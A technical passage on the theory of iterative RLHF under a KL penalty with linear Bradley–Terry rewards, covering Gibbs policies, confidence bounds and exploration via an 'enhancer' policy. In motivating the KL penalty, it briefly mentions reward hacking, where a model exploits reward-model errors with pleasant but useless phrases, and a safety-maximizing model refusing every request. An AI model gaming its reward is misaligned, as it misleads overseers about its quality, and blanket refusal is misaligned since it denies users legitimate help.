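# Iterative batch-online RLHF under a KL penalty with linear rewards: theory and guarantees

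## The learning problem: comparisons, linear rewards and a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. It usually starts from a model already fine-tuned on example answers. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns from many such choices to score responses, and further training pushes the language model towards responses that score well. Most versions also add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

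In production, developers rarely run these steps only once, although diagrams of the method tend to show them that way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as an ongoing process in which developers keep updating the preference data and the reward model. The theory of iterative preference learning is about how many comparisons, and of which responses, developers need in this repeated process to end up with a good model.

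### The loop in practice

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described how Anthropic ran the loop. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model, saw two candidate replies at each turn and chose one. The team gathered about 140,000 comparisons this way before including any from RLHF-trained models. It then retrained the reward model and the language model roughly every week for about five weeks, had the crowdworkers chat with each new model, and collected another 22,000 comparisons. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting models. Because those models had also trained on more data, the team ran a second experiment with dataset size held fixed, and reported that it supported the same conclusion. Bai and colleagues note one remaining confound, which is that the pool of crowdworkers changed during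 the project and probably got better.

Meta did something similar on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, which annotators supplied in weekly batches, and five successive RLHF versions of the chat model. The two responses in each pair came from different model variants, sampled with different amounts of randomness. Meta wanted new comparisons each time because an improving model produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on unfamiliar responses. Meta also kept about 1.5 million open-source comparisons in the training data.

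### Prompts, comparisons and rewards

Xiong, Dong and colleagues formulated this loop as a mathematical problem in *Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback* (2023). They published the final version at ICML as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a practical guide to running the loop with open models, uses the same formulation.

A prompt $x$ arrives at random from a fixed distribution $d_0$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives each possible response $a$ a probability $\pi(a|x)$; here the policy is a language model. Every response has a true reward $r^*(x,a)$, which nobody observes. People only report which of two responses they prefer, and the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links the two:

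$$\Pr(a^1 \text{ beats } a^2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,a^1)-r^*(x,a^2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Since only the difference matters, adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt has no observable effect on the comparisons.

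Bai and colleagues checked the Bradley–Terry sigmoid by comparing their reward models' score differences with the choices crowdworkers made. Reward models trained on helpfulness data alone fitted the curve very well, and models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together were slightly under-confident. This is decent support for the shape of the curve, at least for the kinds of response the crowdworkers saw, but weaker support for a single reward function that everybody shares. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and Bradley–Terry has to treat all such disagreement as noise. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) drops the assumption but keeps the same loop, using an arbitrary function for the probability that one response beats another. Such a function can allow cycles, where A tends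 to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, which no assignment of rewards can produce.

The next assumption concerns the reward itself. Xiong and colleagues take it to be linear:

$$r^*(x,a)=\langle\theta^*,\phi(x,a)\rangle .$$

Here $\phi(x,a)$ is a known vector of $d$ features describing the prompt and response, with length at most 1, and $\theta^*$ is an unknown vector of $d$ weights, with length at most $B$. Learning what people want then means estimating these $d$ weights. The nearest practical counterpart is the last layer of a reward model. Llama 2's reward models, for example, are chat models whose final layer outputs a single score. Assuming linearity amounts to freezing everything below that layer, but in practice developers train the whole network, so the features change during training. Xiong and colleagues say they chose linearity for clarity and that the analysis extends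 to richer classes of reward.

The bound $B$ matters more than it looks. Where the sigmoid is flat, a change in the reward difference barely alters how people vote, so each vote carries little information. The analysis tracks this with

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{-B}+e^{B}},$$

the smallest slope of the sigmoid over reward differences up to $B$. For $B=1$ it is about 0.197, and for $B=5$ about 0.0066. The number of comparisons in the guarantees grows like $1/\gamma^2$, so going from the first value to the second multiplies it by roughly 870. (Strictly, features of length 1 allow reward differences up to $2B$. The formula is right only if the feature *differences* also have length at most 1, and the dependence on $B$ is worse otherwise.)

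### The regularized value and the Gibbs policy

The aim is to find a policy with high reward that stays close to a reference policy $\pi_0$, normally the fine-tuned model from which RLHF starts. Xiong and colleagues score a policy by its regularized value:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r^*(x,a)]-\eta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|x)\big)\Big],$$

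where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a|x)\log\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_0(a|x)}$. The KL coefficient $\eta$ is a positive number that sets the price of moving away from $\pi_0$.

This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix a prompt, drop it from the notation, and take any reward $r$. Define

$$\pi_r(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\eta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\eta}.$$

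Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(a)=\eta\log\frac{\pi_r(a)}{\pi_0(a)}+\eta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective, the terms in $\pi_0$ cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\eta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\eta\log Z-\eta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_r).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi=\pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the unique maximizer. It is called the Gibbs policy, after the distribution of the same form in physics. Any other policy lowers the objective from its maximum by exactly $\eta$ times that policy's KL divergence from the Gibbs policy.

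Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the most likely response has the lowest reward.

| Policy | Response A (reward 0) | Response B (reward 0.5) | Response C (reward 1) | Mean reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gibbs, η = 1 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
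| Gibbs, η = 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 2.18 |

With $\eta=1$ the policy shifts towards the better answers, but A remains the most likely. With $\eta=0.1$ it picks C almost every time. Adding 5 to all three rewards would not change the probabilities in any row, because the extra factor cancels in $Z$. This is convenient because comparisons cannot identify that constant. A response with probability zero under $\pi_0$ keeps probability zero, however good it is.

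Throughout, $\eta$ multiplies the KL penalty, so **a larger $\eta$ means a more conservative policy**. Many papers put $1/\eta$ in front of the penalty instead, which makes their Gibbs policy proportional to $\pi_0 e^{\eta r}$ and reverses the meaning of a large $\eta$, so their formulas need converting before any comparison. *Llama 2* uses the same convention as this report but calls the coefficient $\beta$, which the theory reserves for the width of a confidence bound. Coefficient values are also hard to compare across papers, because the Gibbs policy depends on the reward and $\eta$ only through the ratio $r/\eta$. Meta applied its coefficients of 0.01 and 0.005 to rescaled scores, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.1 that Xiong and colleagues used in their experiments.

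### Why penalize at all?

This is a contextual bandit problem, in which a context (the prompt) arrives, the learner takes one action (the response) and receives feedback on that action only. Earlier theory of learning from comparisons mostly kept the standard goal of maximizing reward alone. The best policy is then typically deterministic, with one top-scoring response per prompt.

Xiong and colleagues argued that a language model should not simply maximize reward. A model that maximized a safety reward, for example, would tend to refuse every request. Maximizing reward can also lead to reward hacking, where a model exploits errors in the reward model, say by repeating pleasant but useless phrases. With the KL penalty, the optimal policy spreads probability over a range of responses, as real language models do, and its divergence from the reference is bounded. Because the optimum does at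 least as well on $J$ as the reference, $\eta$ times its KL divergence from the reference is at most the reward it gains. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\eta=0.1$, the divergence is at most 10. In practice, *Llama 2* reports that the penalty made training steadier and reduced reward hacking.

Reward hacking is a good reason to include a penalty during training, because a policy can exploit errors in the *estimated* reward. But $J$ contains the *true* reward, which has no such errors, so the penalty in $J$ needs a different justification. It makes sense only if the true reward omits something, such as variety or the starting model's general abilities, and closeness to $\pi_0$ is a reasonable proxy for what is missing. If either condition is doubtful, the guarantees need careful reading, because a policy can be optimal for $J$ and still collect much less reward than it could. In the example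 with $\eta=1$, the optimal policy collects 0.38 when 1 was available.

### An oracle for the optimization step

We could compute $Z$ by hand in the three-response example, but a language model has too many possible responses for anyone to do so. The theory therefore assumes a policy improvement oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that takes any reward function and the reference policy and returns the exact Gibbs policy. Real systems approximate the oracle with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), or with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

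The oracle separates errors in estimating the reward from errors in optimizing the policy. If the optimization step is perfect, any remaining error in the final policy must come from a wrong estimate of the reward, and so from too few or badly chosen comparisons. The resulting guarantees don't cover training that fails to reach the Gibbs policy, which matters because PPO is notoriously sensitive to its settings.

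### Batches, and who supplies the labels

The formal loop runs for $T$ batches of $m$ comparisons each. In batch $t$:

1. The algorithm uses all comparisons so far to choose a pair of policies, $\pi_t^1$ and $\pi_t^2$.
2. It draws $m$ prompts from $d_0$ and samples one response from each policy for every prompt.
3. A person labels each pair, following the Bradley–Terry model, and the $m$ labelled pairs join the data.

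The main policy $\pi_t^1$ is the Gibbs policy of the latest reward estimate. The other policy, which Xiong and colleagues call the enhancer, is chosen to make the comparisons informative. The algorithm succeeds if the $J$ of at least one of its main policies is within a small $\epsilon$ of the maximum. The measure of its efficiency is the total number of new labels, $mT$.

Both policies stay fixed within a batch because retraining a language model takes a lot of compute. Classical bandit theory often takes $m=1$ and updates after every comparison, which would be impractical here. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes the trade-off in a scheme it calls periodic RLHF, which retrains the reward model and the policy from their original starting points on all the data so far. It does this once every 400 of the paper's batches, which are smaller than the batches here. Shorter intervals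 improve performance but require training more models. The paper's own algorithm avoids this problem by updating both models incrementally as choices come in. The batch protocol describes the periodic scheme well, but fits the incremental algorithm less closely.

The problem has three settings, which differ in what data the algorithm may use. In the offline setting, it has a fixed set of comparisons and cannot collect more. In the online setting, it can request new human labels in every batch, possibly starting with no data. The hybrid setting combines an initial dataset with new labels. This is the closest to what Meta did, starting with about 1.5 million comparisons and collecting 1.4 million more along the way. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction between offline and online.

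A team can train a reward model once, have the language model write thousands of new responses, score them with that reward model and train on the results. Xiong and colleagues rightly class this as offline, even when it runs for many rounds, though people often mistake it for online learning. The reward model learned from the old comparisons, so its scores add no new evidence about what people prefer. PPO against a fixed reward model is offline for the same reason. Such methods can still beat direct training on the original comparisons, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to reward models generalizing better than policies do.

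Experiments blur this distinction because researchers often replace the human annotators with a model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a "gold" reward model, much larger than the ones being trained, supplies the preference labels. Xiong and colleagues did the same with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, giving their hybrid method 25,000 comparisons at the start and 52,000 more during training. These experiments count as online or hybrid because the gold model stands in for $r^*$ and each label it adds gives the learner new information.

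## Re-estimating the reward after each batch

When a batch of labels arrives, the algorithm discards its old reward estimate and fits a new one to every comparison so far, including any offline data it started with. Write $z=\phi(x,a^1)-\phi(x,a^2)$ for the feature difference of a comparison, and let $y$ be 1 if the person preferred $a^1$ and 0 otherwise. With a linear reward, the Bradley–Terry model gives $a^1$ a winning probability of $\sigma(\langle\theta,z\rangle)$, so the log-likelihood of a dataset $\mathcal D$ is

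$$\ell_{\mathcal D}(\theta)=\sum_{(z,y)\in\mathcal D}\Big[y\log\sigma(\langle\theta,z\rangle)+(1-y)\log\sigma(-\langle\theta,z\rangle)\Big].$$

Xiong and colleagues choose the $\theta$ of length at most $B$ that maximizes this log-likelihood. The estimation is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, without an intercept. The log-likelihood is concave, so a standard solver will find the maximum.

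Suppose there is one feature, and people compare the same pair of responses 100 times. The feature difference is 1 and the true weight is $\theta^*=1$, so the better response should win about 73 times. If it wins 77 times, the estimate is $\log(77/23)$, or about 1.2. If it wins all 100, the likelihood keeps rising as $\theta$ grows, so it has no maximum. With the limit on length, the estimate in this case is $B$.

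### What comparisons can identify

The likelihood depends on the features only through $z$. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as the length of the question, therefore cancels in every comparison. This is harmless because such a feature shifts the rewards of all responses to a given prompt by the same amount.

Other gaps in the data do matter. For example, if length is a feature but the two responses in every collected pair are equally long, the comparisons contain no information about the weight on length. The policy can still produce longer or shorter responses, and the lengths it favors will depend on whatever weight the fit returns.

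The covariance matrix keeps track of this:

$$\Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_{(z,y)\in\mathcal D} z z^\top .$$

Each comparison adds to $\Sigma$ in the direction of its own feature difference. The small multiple of the identity makes $\Sigma$ invertible even when some direction has no data. $\Sigma$ doesn't depend on the labels $y$, so a learner can compute how a comparison would change it before anyone labels that comparison.

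### How far off the estimate can be

For a vector $v$, write $\|v\|_\Sigma=\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}$. This length counts an error heavily in directions with many comparisons and lightly elsewhere. Xiong and colleagues take the following bound from earlier work on logistic models. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted $\hat\theta$ satisfies

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2}+\lambda B^2},$$

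where $C$ is an absolute constant. The right-hand side is the confidence width $\beta$. For a loop with $T$ refits they use a $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d\log(T/\delta)}/\gamma$, so that the bound holds at every refit at once.

A short calculation shows where $1/\gamma$ comes from. Let $\Delta=\hat\theta-\theta^*$, and let $S$ be the gradient of the log-likelihood at $\theta^*$, which is $\sum (y-\sigma(\langle\theta^*,z\rangle))z$. This is pure voting noise with mean zero, and its length in the $\Sigma^{-1}$ norm is around $\sqrt d$, up to logarithms, however many comparisons there are. The log-likelihood also curves downwards, by at least $\gamma$ times the squared feature difference for each comparison. Since $\hat\theta$ fits at least as well as $\theta^*$,

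$$0\;\le\;\ell_{\mathcal D}(\hat\theta)-\ell_{\mathcal D}(\theta^*)\;\le\;\langle S,\Delta\rangle-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum\langle\Delta,z\rangle^2 .$$

Ignoring $\lambda$, the sum on the right is $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2$, and the noise term is at most about $\sqrt d\,\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$. Rearranging gives $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma\lesssim 2\sqrt d/\gamma$. A flatter sigmoid lets the noise move the estimate further before the likelihood drops noticeably.

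For $B=1$, $1/\gamma$ is about 5.1, and for $B=5$ it is about 150. With ten features and all other constants set to 1, the width goes from 16 to 476. (If reward differences really can reach $2B$, as features of length 1 permit, $1/\gamma$ is 9.5 and about 22,000 instead.)

With the same 100 votes, a large $B$ makes the reward harder to estimate. If the true reward difference is 5, the worse response wins only 0.67% of the time. There is then about a 51% chance that it wins none of the 100 votes, in which case the fit returns its upper limit. We can't tell from those votes whether the difference is 5 or 8.

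Xiong and colleagues set $\lambda$ to order $d\log(T/\delta)/(\gamma^2B^2)$, which balances the two terms under the square root. In $\Sigma$, this has the same effect as $\lambda$ comparisons already made in every direction. With ten features, and ignoring the logarithm, $\lambda$ is about 260 for $B=1$ and 9,000 for $B=5$. Until a direction has received that many real comparisons, the bound adds little to what the limit $\|\theta\|\le B$ already guarantees.

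### From past error to new error

The next batch will contain pairs nobody has compared before. For a new pair with feature difference $z$, the error in the predicted reward difference is $\langle\hat\theta-\theta^*,z\rangle$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied after multiplying and dividing by $\Sigma^{1/2}$, gives

$$|\langle\hat\theta-\theta^*,z\rangle|\;\le\;\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma\,\|z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\;\le\;\beta\,\|z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} .$$

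The factor $\|z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}=\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}$ is the uncertainty of the comparison. For a given $z$, it depends only on which pairs people have compared, and $\beta$ contains all the statistical terms.

Suppose there are two features and $\lambda=1$, and that 100 past comparisons differed by 1 in the first feature only and 4 differed by 1 in the second only. Then $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries 101 and 5. A new pair that differs by 1 in the first feature only has uncertainty 0.10, and one that differs by 1 in the second only has 0.45. A pair with difference $(0.6, 0.8)$ has uncertainty 0.36. Nearly all of this comes from the second feature, so more comparisons of the first would barely reduce it.

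Xiong and colleagues' batched algorithm divides the sum in $\Sigma$ by $m$. This multiplies the uncertainty by $\sqrt m$ and divides $\beta$ by $\sqrt m$, so their product doesn't change if $\lambda$ is scaled to match.

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) uses a definition of uncertainty that works for arbitrary classes of reward functions. For any two candidate rewards, it divides their disagreement on the new comparison by the square root of the sum of $\lambda$ and their squared disagreements on past comparisons. The uncertainty is the largest such ratio over all pairs of candidates. It is large if two rewards can agree on all past comparisons and still differ on the new one. For linear rewards, this is the same as the linear measure, apart from how $\lambda$ enters.

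### A direction cannot stay surprising

A learner that keeps choosing uncertain comparisons will run out of them. The result behind this is the elliptical potential lemma, and its proof needs little more than a determinant. Let $u_t=\|z_t\|_{\Sigma_t^{-1}}$ be the uncertainty of comparison $t$, given the data before it. Adding the comparison changes the determinant of $\Sigma$ by an exact factor:

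$$\det\Sigma_{t+1}=\det\Sigma_t\,(1+u_t^2).$$

Every surprising comparison therefore inflates the determinant. But the determinant can't grow quickly. If each $z_t$ has length at most 1, the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ after $n$ comparisons add up to at most $d\lambda+n$, so their product is at most $(\lambda+n/d)^d$. Taking logarithms, and using $\min\{1,u^2\}\le 2\log(1+u^2)$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\min\{1,u_t^2\}\;\le\;2d\log\Big(1+\frac{n}{d\lambda}\Big).$$

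With one feature, $\lambda=1$ and every difference equal to 1, the squared uncertainties are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so their sum grows logarithmically with the number of comparisons. With $d$ features there are, in effect, $d$ such series. For ten features and $\lambda=1$, the average squared uncertainty is at most about 0.09 over 1,000 comparisons and 0.002 over 100,000.

Xiong and colleagues also quote a version that counts surprises directly: the uncertainty can exceed a threshold $c$ at most

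$$\frac{3d}{\log(1+c^2)}\log\Big(1+\frac{1}{\lambda\log(1+c^2)}\Big)$$

times. For ten features, $\lambda=1$ and $c=0.5$, this is 228 times, however long the sequence runs.

The lemma assumes that $\Sigma$ updates after every comparison. In the batched loop, all $m$ pairs of a batch may test the same direction before the next refit, so the number of batches has to grow with $d$. The lemma also covers only the comparisons the learner makes, while the final policy's performance depends on the difference between its own responses and the optimal policy's. The enhancer is needed because the learner can't sample from the optimal policy to make that comparison.

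### From reward error to policy error

Let $\pi$ be the main policy, which is the Gibbs policy for the estimated reward $\hat r=\langle\hat\theta,\phi\rangle$, and let $\pi^*$ be the Gibbs policy for the true reward. The earlier derivation of the Gibbs policy showed that any policy falls short of the maximum by $\eta$ times its KL divergence from the maximizer. Applied to the true reward, and averaged over prompts,

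$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\eta\,\mathbb E_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

This is exact, but it contains no $\hat\theta$, so it doesn't yet connect the loss to the quality of the fit. To make the connection, let $\hat J$ be the regularized value computed with the estimated reward. The policy $\pi$ maximizes $\hat J$, so the same fact with the roles reversed gives $\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi)=-\eta\,\mathbb E_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi)$. Now split the loss:

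$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big].$$

In the outer brackets the KL penalties cancel and only reward errors remain. Writing $\phi(x,\pi)$ for the average feature vector of responses drawn from $\pi$,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\big\langle\hat\theta-\theta^*,\,\phi(x,\pi)-\phi(x,\pi^*)\big\rangle-\eta\,\mathbb E_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi).$$

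Xiong and colleagues build their guarantees on this decomposition. Combining it with the exact formula for the loss gives

$$\eta\,\mathbb E_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi)\big]=\mathbb E_x\big\langle\hat\theta-\theta^*,\,\phi(x,\pi)-\phi(x,\pi^*)\big\rangle .$$

The inner product is the reward error in the directions where the two policies differ, and it equals $\eta$ times the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences between them.

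In the earlier example, the pair has feature difference 1 and $\theta^*=1$. With $\eta=0.5$ and a reference policy that picks each response half the time, the optimal policy chooses the better response with probability $\sigma(1/0.5)$, about 0.881. The policy computed from the estimate 1.2, based on the 77 wins, chooses it with probability 0.917.

| Estimate of θ | Probability of better response | Loss in J | Inner product | Reward error × 1 |
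|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.917 | 0.0034 | 0.0072 | 0.2 |
| 1.02 | 0.885 | 0.00004 | 0.00008 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.832 | 0.0051 | 0.0098 | 0.2 |

The reference policy loses 0.217, so even a 20% error in $\theta$ loses less than 3% of the available improvement. Underestimating $\theta$ loses more than overestimating it here. The last column gives the bound that follows from knowing only that the two policies' average features differ by at most 1. For an estimate of 1.2, this bound is nearly 60 times the actual loss.

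When the reward error falls tenfold, from 0.2 to 0.02, the last column falls tenfold but the loss falls about 80-fold. The loss falls faster because a smaller reward error also brings the two policies closer together, so both factors of the inner product shrink. By a Taylor expansion, the loss equals $1/(2\eta)$ times the variance of the reward error $\hat r-r^*$, averaged over prompts, under the Gibbs policy of some reward between $\hat r$ and $r^*$. Wang and colleagues prove a slightly looser bound, $1/\eta$ times the expected squared error, which also holds for nonlinear rewards.

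Reward error falls like $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ well-chosen comparisons, so a loss that depends on the square of that error falls like $1/n$. Xiong and colleagues get $1/\sqrt n$ because they carry the negative KL term through to their theorems but never use it to shrink the rest of the bound. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, criticize earlier analyses, including that of Xiong and colleagues, for this. They claim the first proof that on the order of $1/\epsilon$ samples are enough under a KL penalty, where earlier results needed $1/\epsilon^2$.

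Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, applies the two-KL identity to problems with many successive decisions and finds both rates, with the faster one applying once the target accuracy $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\eta$. For large samples, Liu also derives the exact loss, which is again a variance of the estimation error divided by $2\eta$. The formula matched the measured loss to within 2.1% on seven small simulated problems. These problems had finitely many states and known rewards, so this agreement is better evidence for the mathematics than for any claim about language models.

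The fast rate applies only when the goal is to maximize $J$ itself. Liu points out that a learner who uses the penalty only to get within $\epsilon$ of the highest unpenalized reward must set $\eta$ to roughly $\epsilon$ or less, which puts the problem back in the slow $1/\epsilon^2$ regime. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, also get fast rates with penalties other than KL. They attribute these rates to strong convexity, meaning that the penalty curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere.

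### Does the width have to grow like 1/γ?

In the one-pair example, the standard error of the fitted weight after $n$ votes is about $1/\sqrt{n\,\sigma'(1)} = 2.3/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the sigmoid. For 100 votes, this is 0.23. The confidence bound with its constant set to 1 gives $5.1/\sqrt n$. If the true reward difference is 5 instead, the standard error is $12/\sqrt n$ once there are enough votes that some favor the worse response, and the bound gives $150/\sqrt n$. In this example, the standard error grows like $1/\sqrt\gamma$, while the bound grows like $1/\gamma$.

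The extra factor comes from the step that replaced every comparison's curvature with the worst case. *UCB-based Algorithms for Multinomial Logistic Regression Bandits* (2021) gives the same explanation for choices among several outcomes. A global bound on curvature puts the worst-case slope into the radius and enlarges the confidence set. The paper's simulations show regret rising as $1/\gamma$ goes from 30 to 60 to 100. But the algorithm uses a bound on $1/\gamma$ to set its exploration bonus, so some of that rise may come from exploring too much.

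Work on logistic bandits gives sharper bounds. In this setting, a learner picks one action at a time and sees a yes or no whose probability follows the sigmoid. A Bradley–Terry comparison fits this setting, with $z$ as the action's features. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) weights each past observation by the sigmoid's slope at that observation's predicted value. The worst-case factor then multiplies only the squared uncertainty, which shrinks faster than the leading term. Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*, also avoid the direct $1/\gamma$ dependence, with a bound for each action that depends on the variance of that action's own outcomes. Their bound requires a fixed design, in which earlier votes don't influence the choice of later comparisons, and the iterative loop violates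 this condition.

*Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion* (2023) seems to fit this loop best, because it uses the same norm-constrained maximum-likelihood estimate. Its confidence set contains every $\theta$ whose log-likelihood is within a fixed amount of the maximum. The set is convex and is wider in directions where the preference data give little information, so it doesn't require a single worst-case slope for the sigmoid.

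These results carry over only in part. Logistic bandits usually measure regret in the probability of a yes, and where the sigmoid is flat, a large error in reward makes only a small error in probability. The Gibbs policy depends on the reward itself, so a flat sigmoid doesn't reduce its error in this way. Weighting observations by their own slopes should still replace $1/\gamma$ with $1/\sqrt\gamma$ in the leading term, and so $1/\gamma^2$ with $1/\gamma$ in the number of comparisons. For $B=5$ that means a factor of 150 instead of about 22,600. Some dependence on $1/\gamma$ is probably unavoidable, because Jun and colleagues prove a lower bound that contains it for a family of problems in which the learner only has to identify the best action.

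As of October 2026, no published analysis of the KL-penalized loop appears to have made the substitution. Xiong and colleagues cite the 2020 logistic-bandit work for their confidence bound, but they use the form with the worst-case slope. Later analyses mostly avoid the issue. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the same maximum-likelihood refit without confidence bounds and assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues make the same assumption about rewards. The slope at the true rewards is then never below 0.197, and $\gamma$ is absorbed into the constants. The assumption limits how strong preferences can be, because the Bradley–Terry model fixes the scale of the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best possible response to a prompt beats the worst at most 73% of the time.

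## Choosing which responses to compare

The learner can't sample from the optimal policy, so it has to use the enhancer instead. Xiong and colleagues therefore treat the two responses in each pair differently.

The main policy supplies the first response and exploits the latest reward estimate without accounting for uncertainty. The enhancer supplies the second response. Because the aim is to find one good main policy, the enhancer's own quality hardly matters, so there is a lot of freedom in choosing it.

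### Two samples from the same policy

It would be simpler to draw both responses from the main policy. For two independent draws, the feature difference $z$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E[zz^\top\mid x]=2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[\phi(x,a)],$$

so each pair adds to $\Sigma$, on average, in proportion to how much the policy's responses vary. A policy that has nearly settled on one kind of response adds almost nothing.

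For the earlier prompt with responses A, B and C and rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, the Gibbs policy with $\eta=1$ produces the same response twice in 36% of pairs. With $\eta=0.1$, this rises to 96%, and A appears in only about one pair in 1,900.

Language models seldom repeat a long answer word for word, but two answers can differ in wording and agree on everything a rater cares about. In an example from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, the task is to classify a remark about water intake as positive or negative. Among sixteen sampled responses, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

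If the policy already concentrates on the right responses, the lack of variety does little harm. Near the optimum, the loss depends on the variance of the reward error under the policy. That variance depends on the same covariance, so directions in which the responses hardly vary add little to the loss. The argument for greedy sampling, which uses no uncertainty bonus, relies on this.

Problems arise when the policy settles on the wrong response. Suppose unlucky early labels give estimated rewards of 0, 0.5 and 0, so that C looks no better than A. With $\eta=0.1$, the main policy picks B 98% of the time, whereas the optimal policy picks C 98% of the time. C then appears in about one pair in 226. Until enough pairs containing C arrive, the main policy's regularized value is 0.39 below the optimal policy's, a loss of about three quarters of the improvement available over the reference policy.

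### The enhancer's rule

Let $\pi$ be the main policy and $x_1,\dots,x_m$ the prompts in the batch, which the algorithm sees before it chooses the enhancer. For any candidate policy $\pi'$, define the total uncertainty relative to the main policy as

$$\Gamma(\pi')=\beta\sum_{i=1}^m\big\|\phi(x_i,\pi')-\phi(x_i,\pi)\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} .$$

The candidates are the Gibbs policies for rewards with weights of length at most $B$. The enhancer is the candidate with the largest $\Gamma(\pi')$ among those in the set

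$$\Pi_t=\Big\{\pi' :\ \eta\sum_{i=1}^m D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi'(\cdot|x_i)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x_i)\big)\le\Gamma(\pi')\Big\}.$$

The left side of the constraint is the price of moving away from the main policy, and the right side measures how much the comparison could reveal. The set always contains the main policy itself, for which both sides are zero. (The algorithm as Xiong and colleagues print it averages the KL term over prompts but sums the uncertainty. Their proof sums both, as here.)

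Suppose there is one prompt with two responses, and the main policy picks its favored response 90% of the time. Let $u$ be the uncertainty of comparing the two responses. If the enhancer picks the favored response with probability $q$, its uncertainty relative to the main policy is $|q-0.9|\,u$. The constraint then depends on the data and on $\eta$ only through $\beta u/\eta$.

| βu/η | Main policy's probability of the disfavored response | Enhancer's probability of the disfavored response |
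|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 2.56 or more | 0.10 | 1.00 |

When the data say little about the pair, the enhancer always picks the response that the main policy disfavors. As comparisons accumulate, $u$ shrinks and the enhancer moves back towards the main policy. (The limit on the length of the weights keeps the last entry slightly below 1.)

The theoretical constants make this exploration very aggressive. For ten features and $B=1$, the confidence width with its constants set to 1 is about 16. With $\eta=0.1$, the ratio in the first column is then $160u$, which stays above 2.56 until $u$ falls below 0.016. Reducing $u$ that far takes about 3,900 comparisons of this one pair, including the comparisons that $\lambda$ is equivalent to.

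### Why the optimal policy is always a candidate

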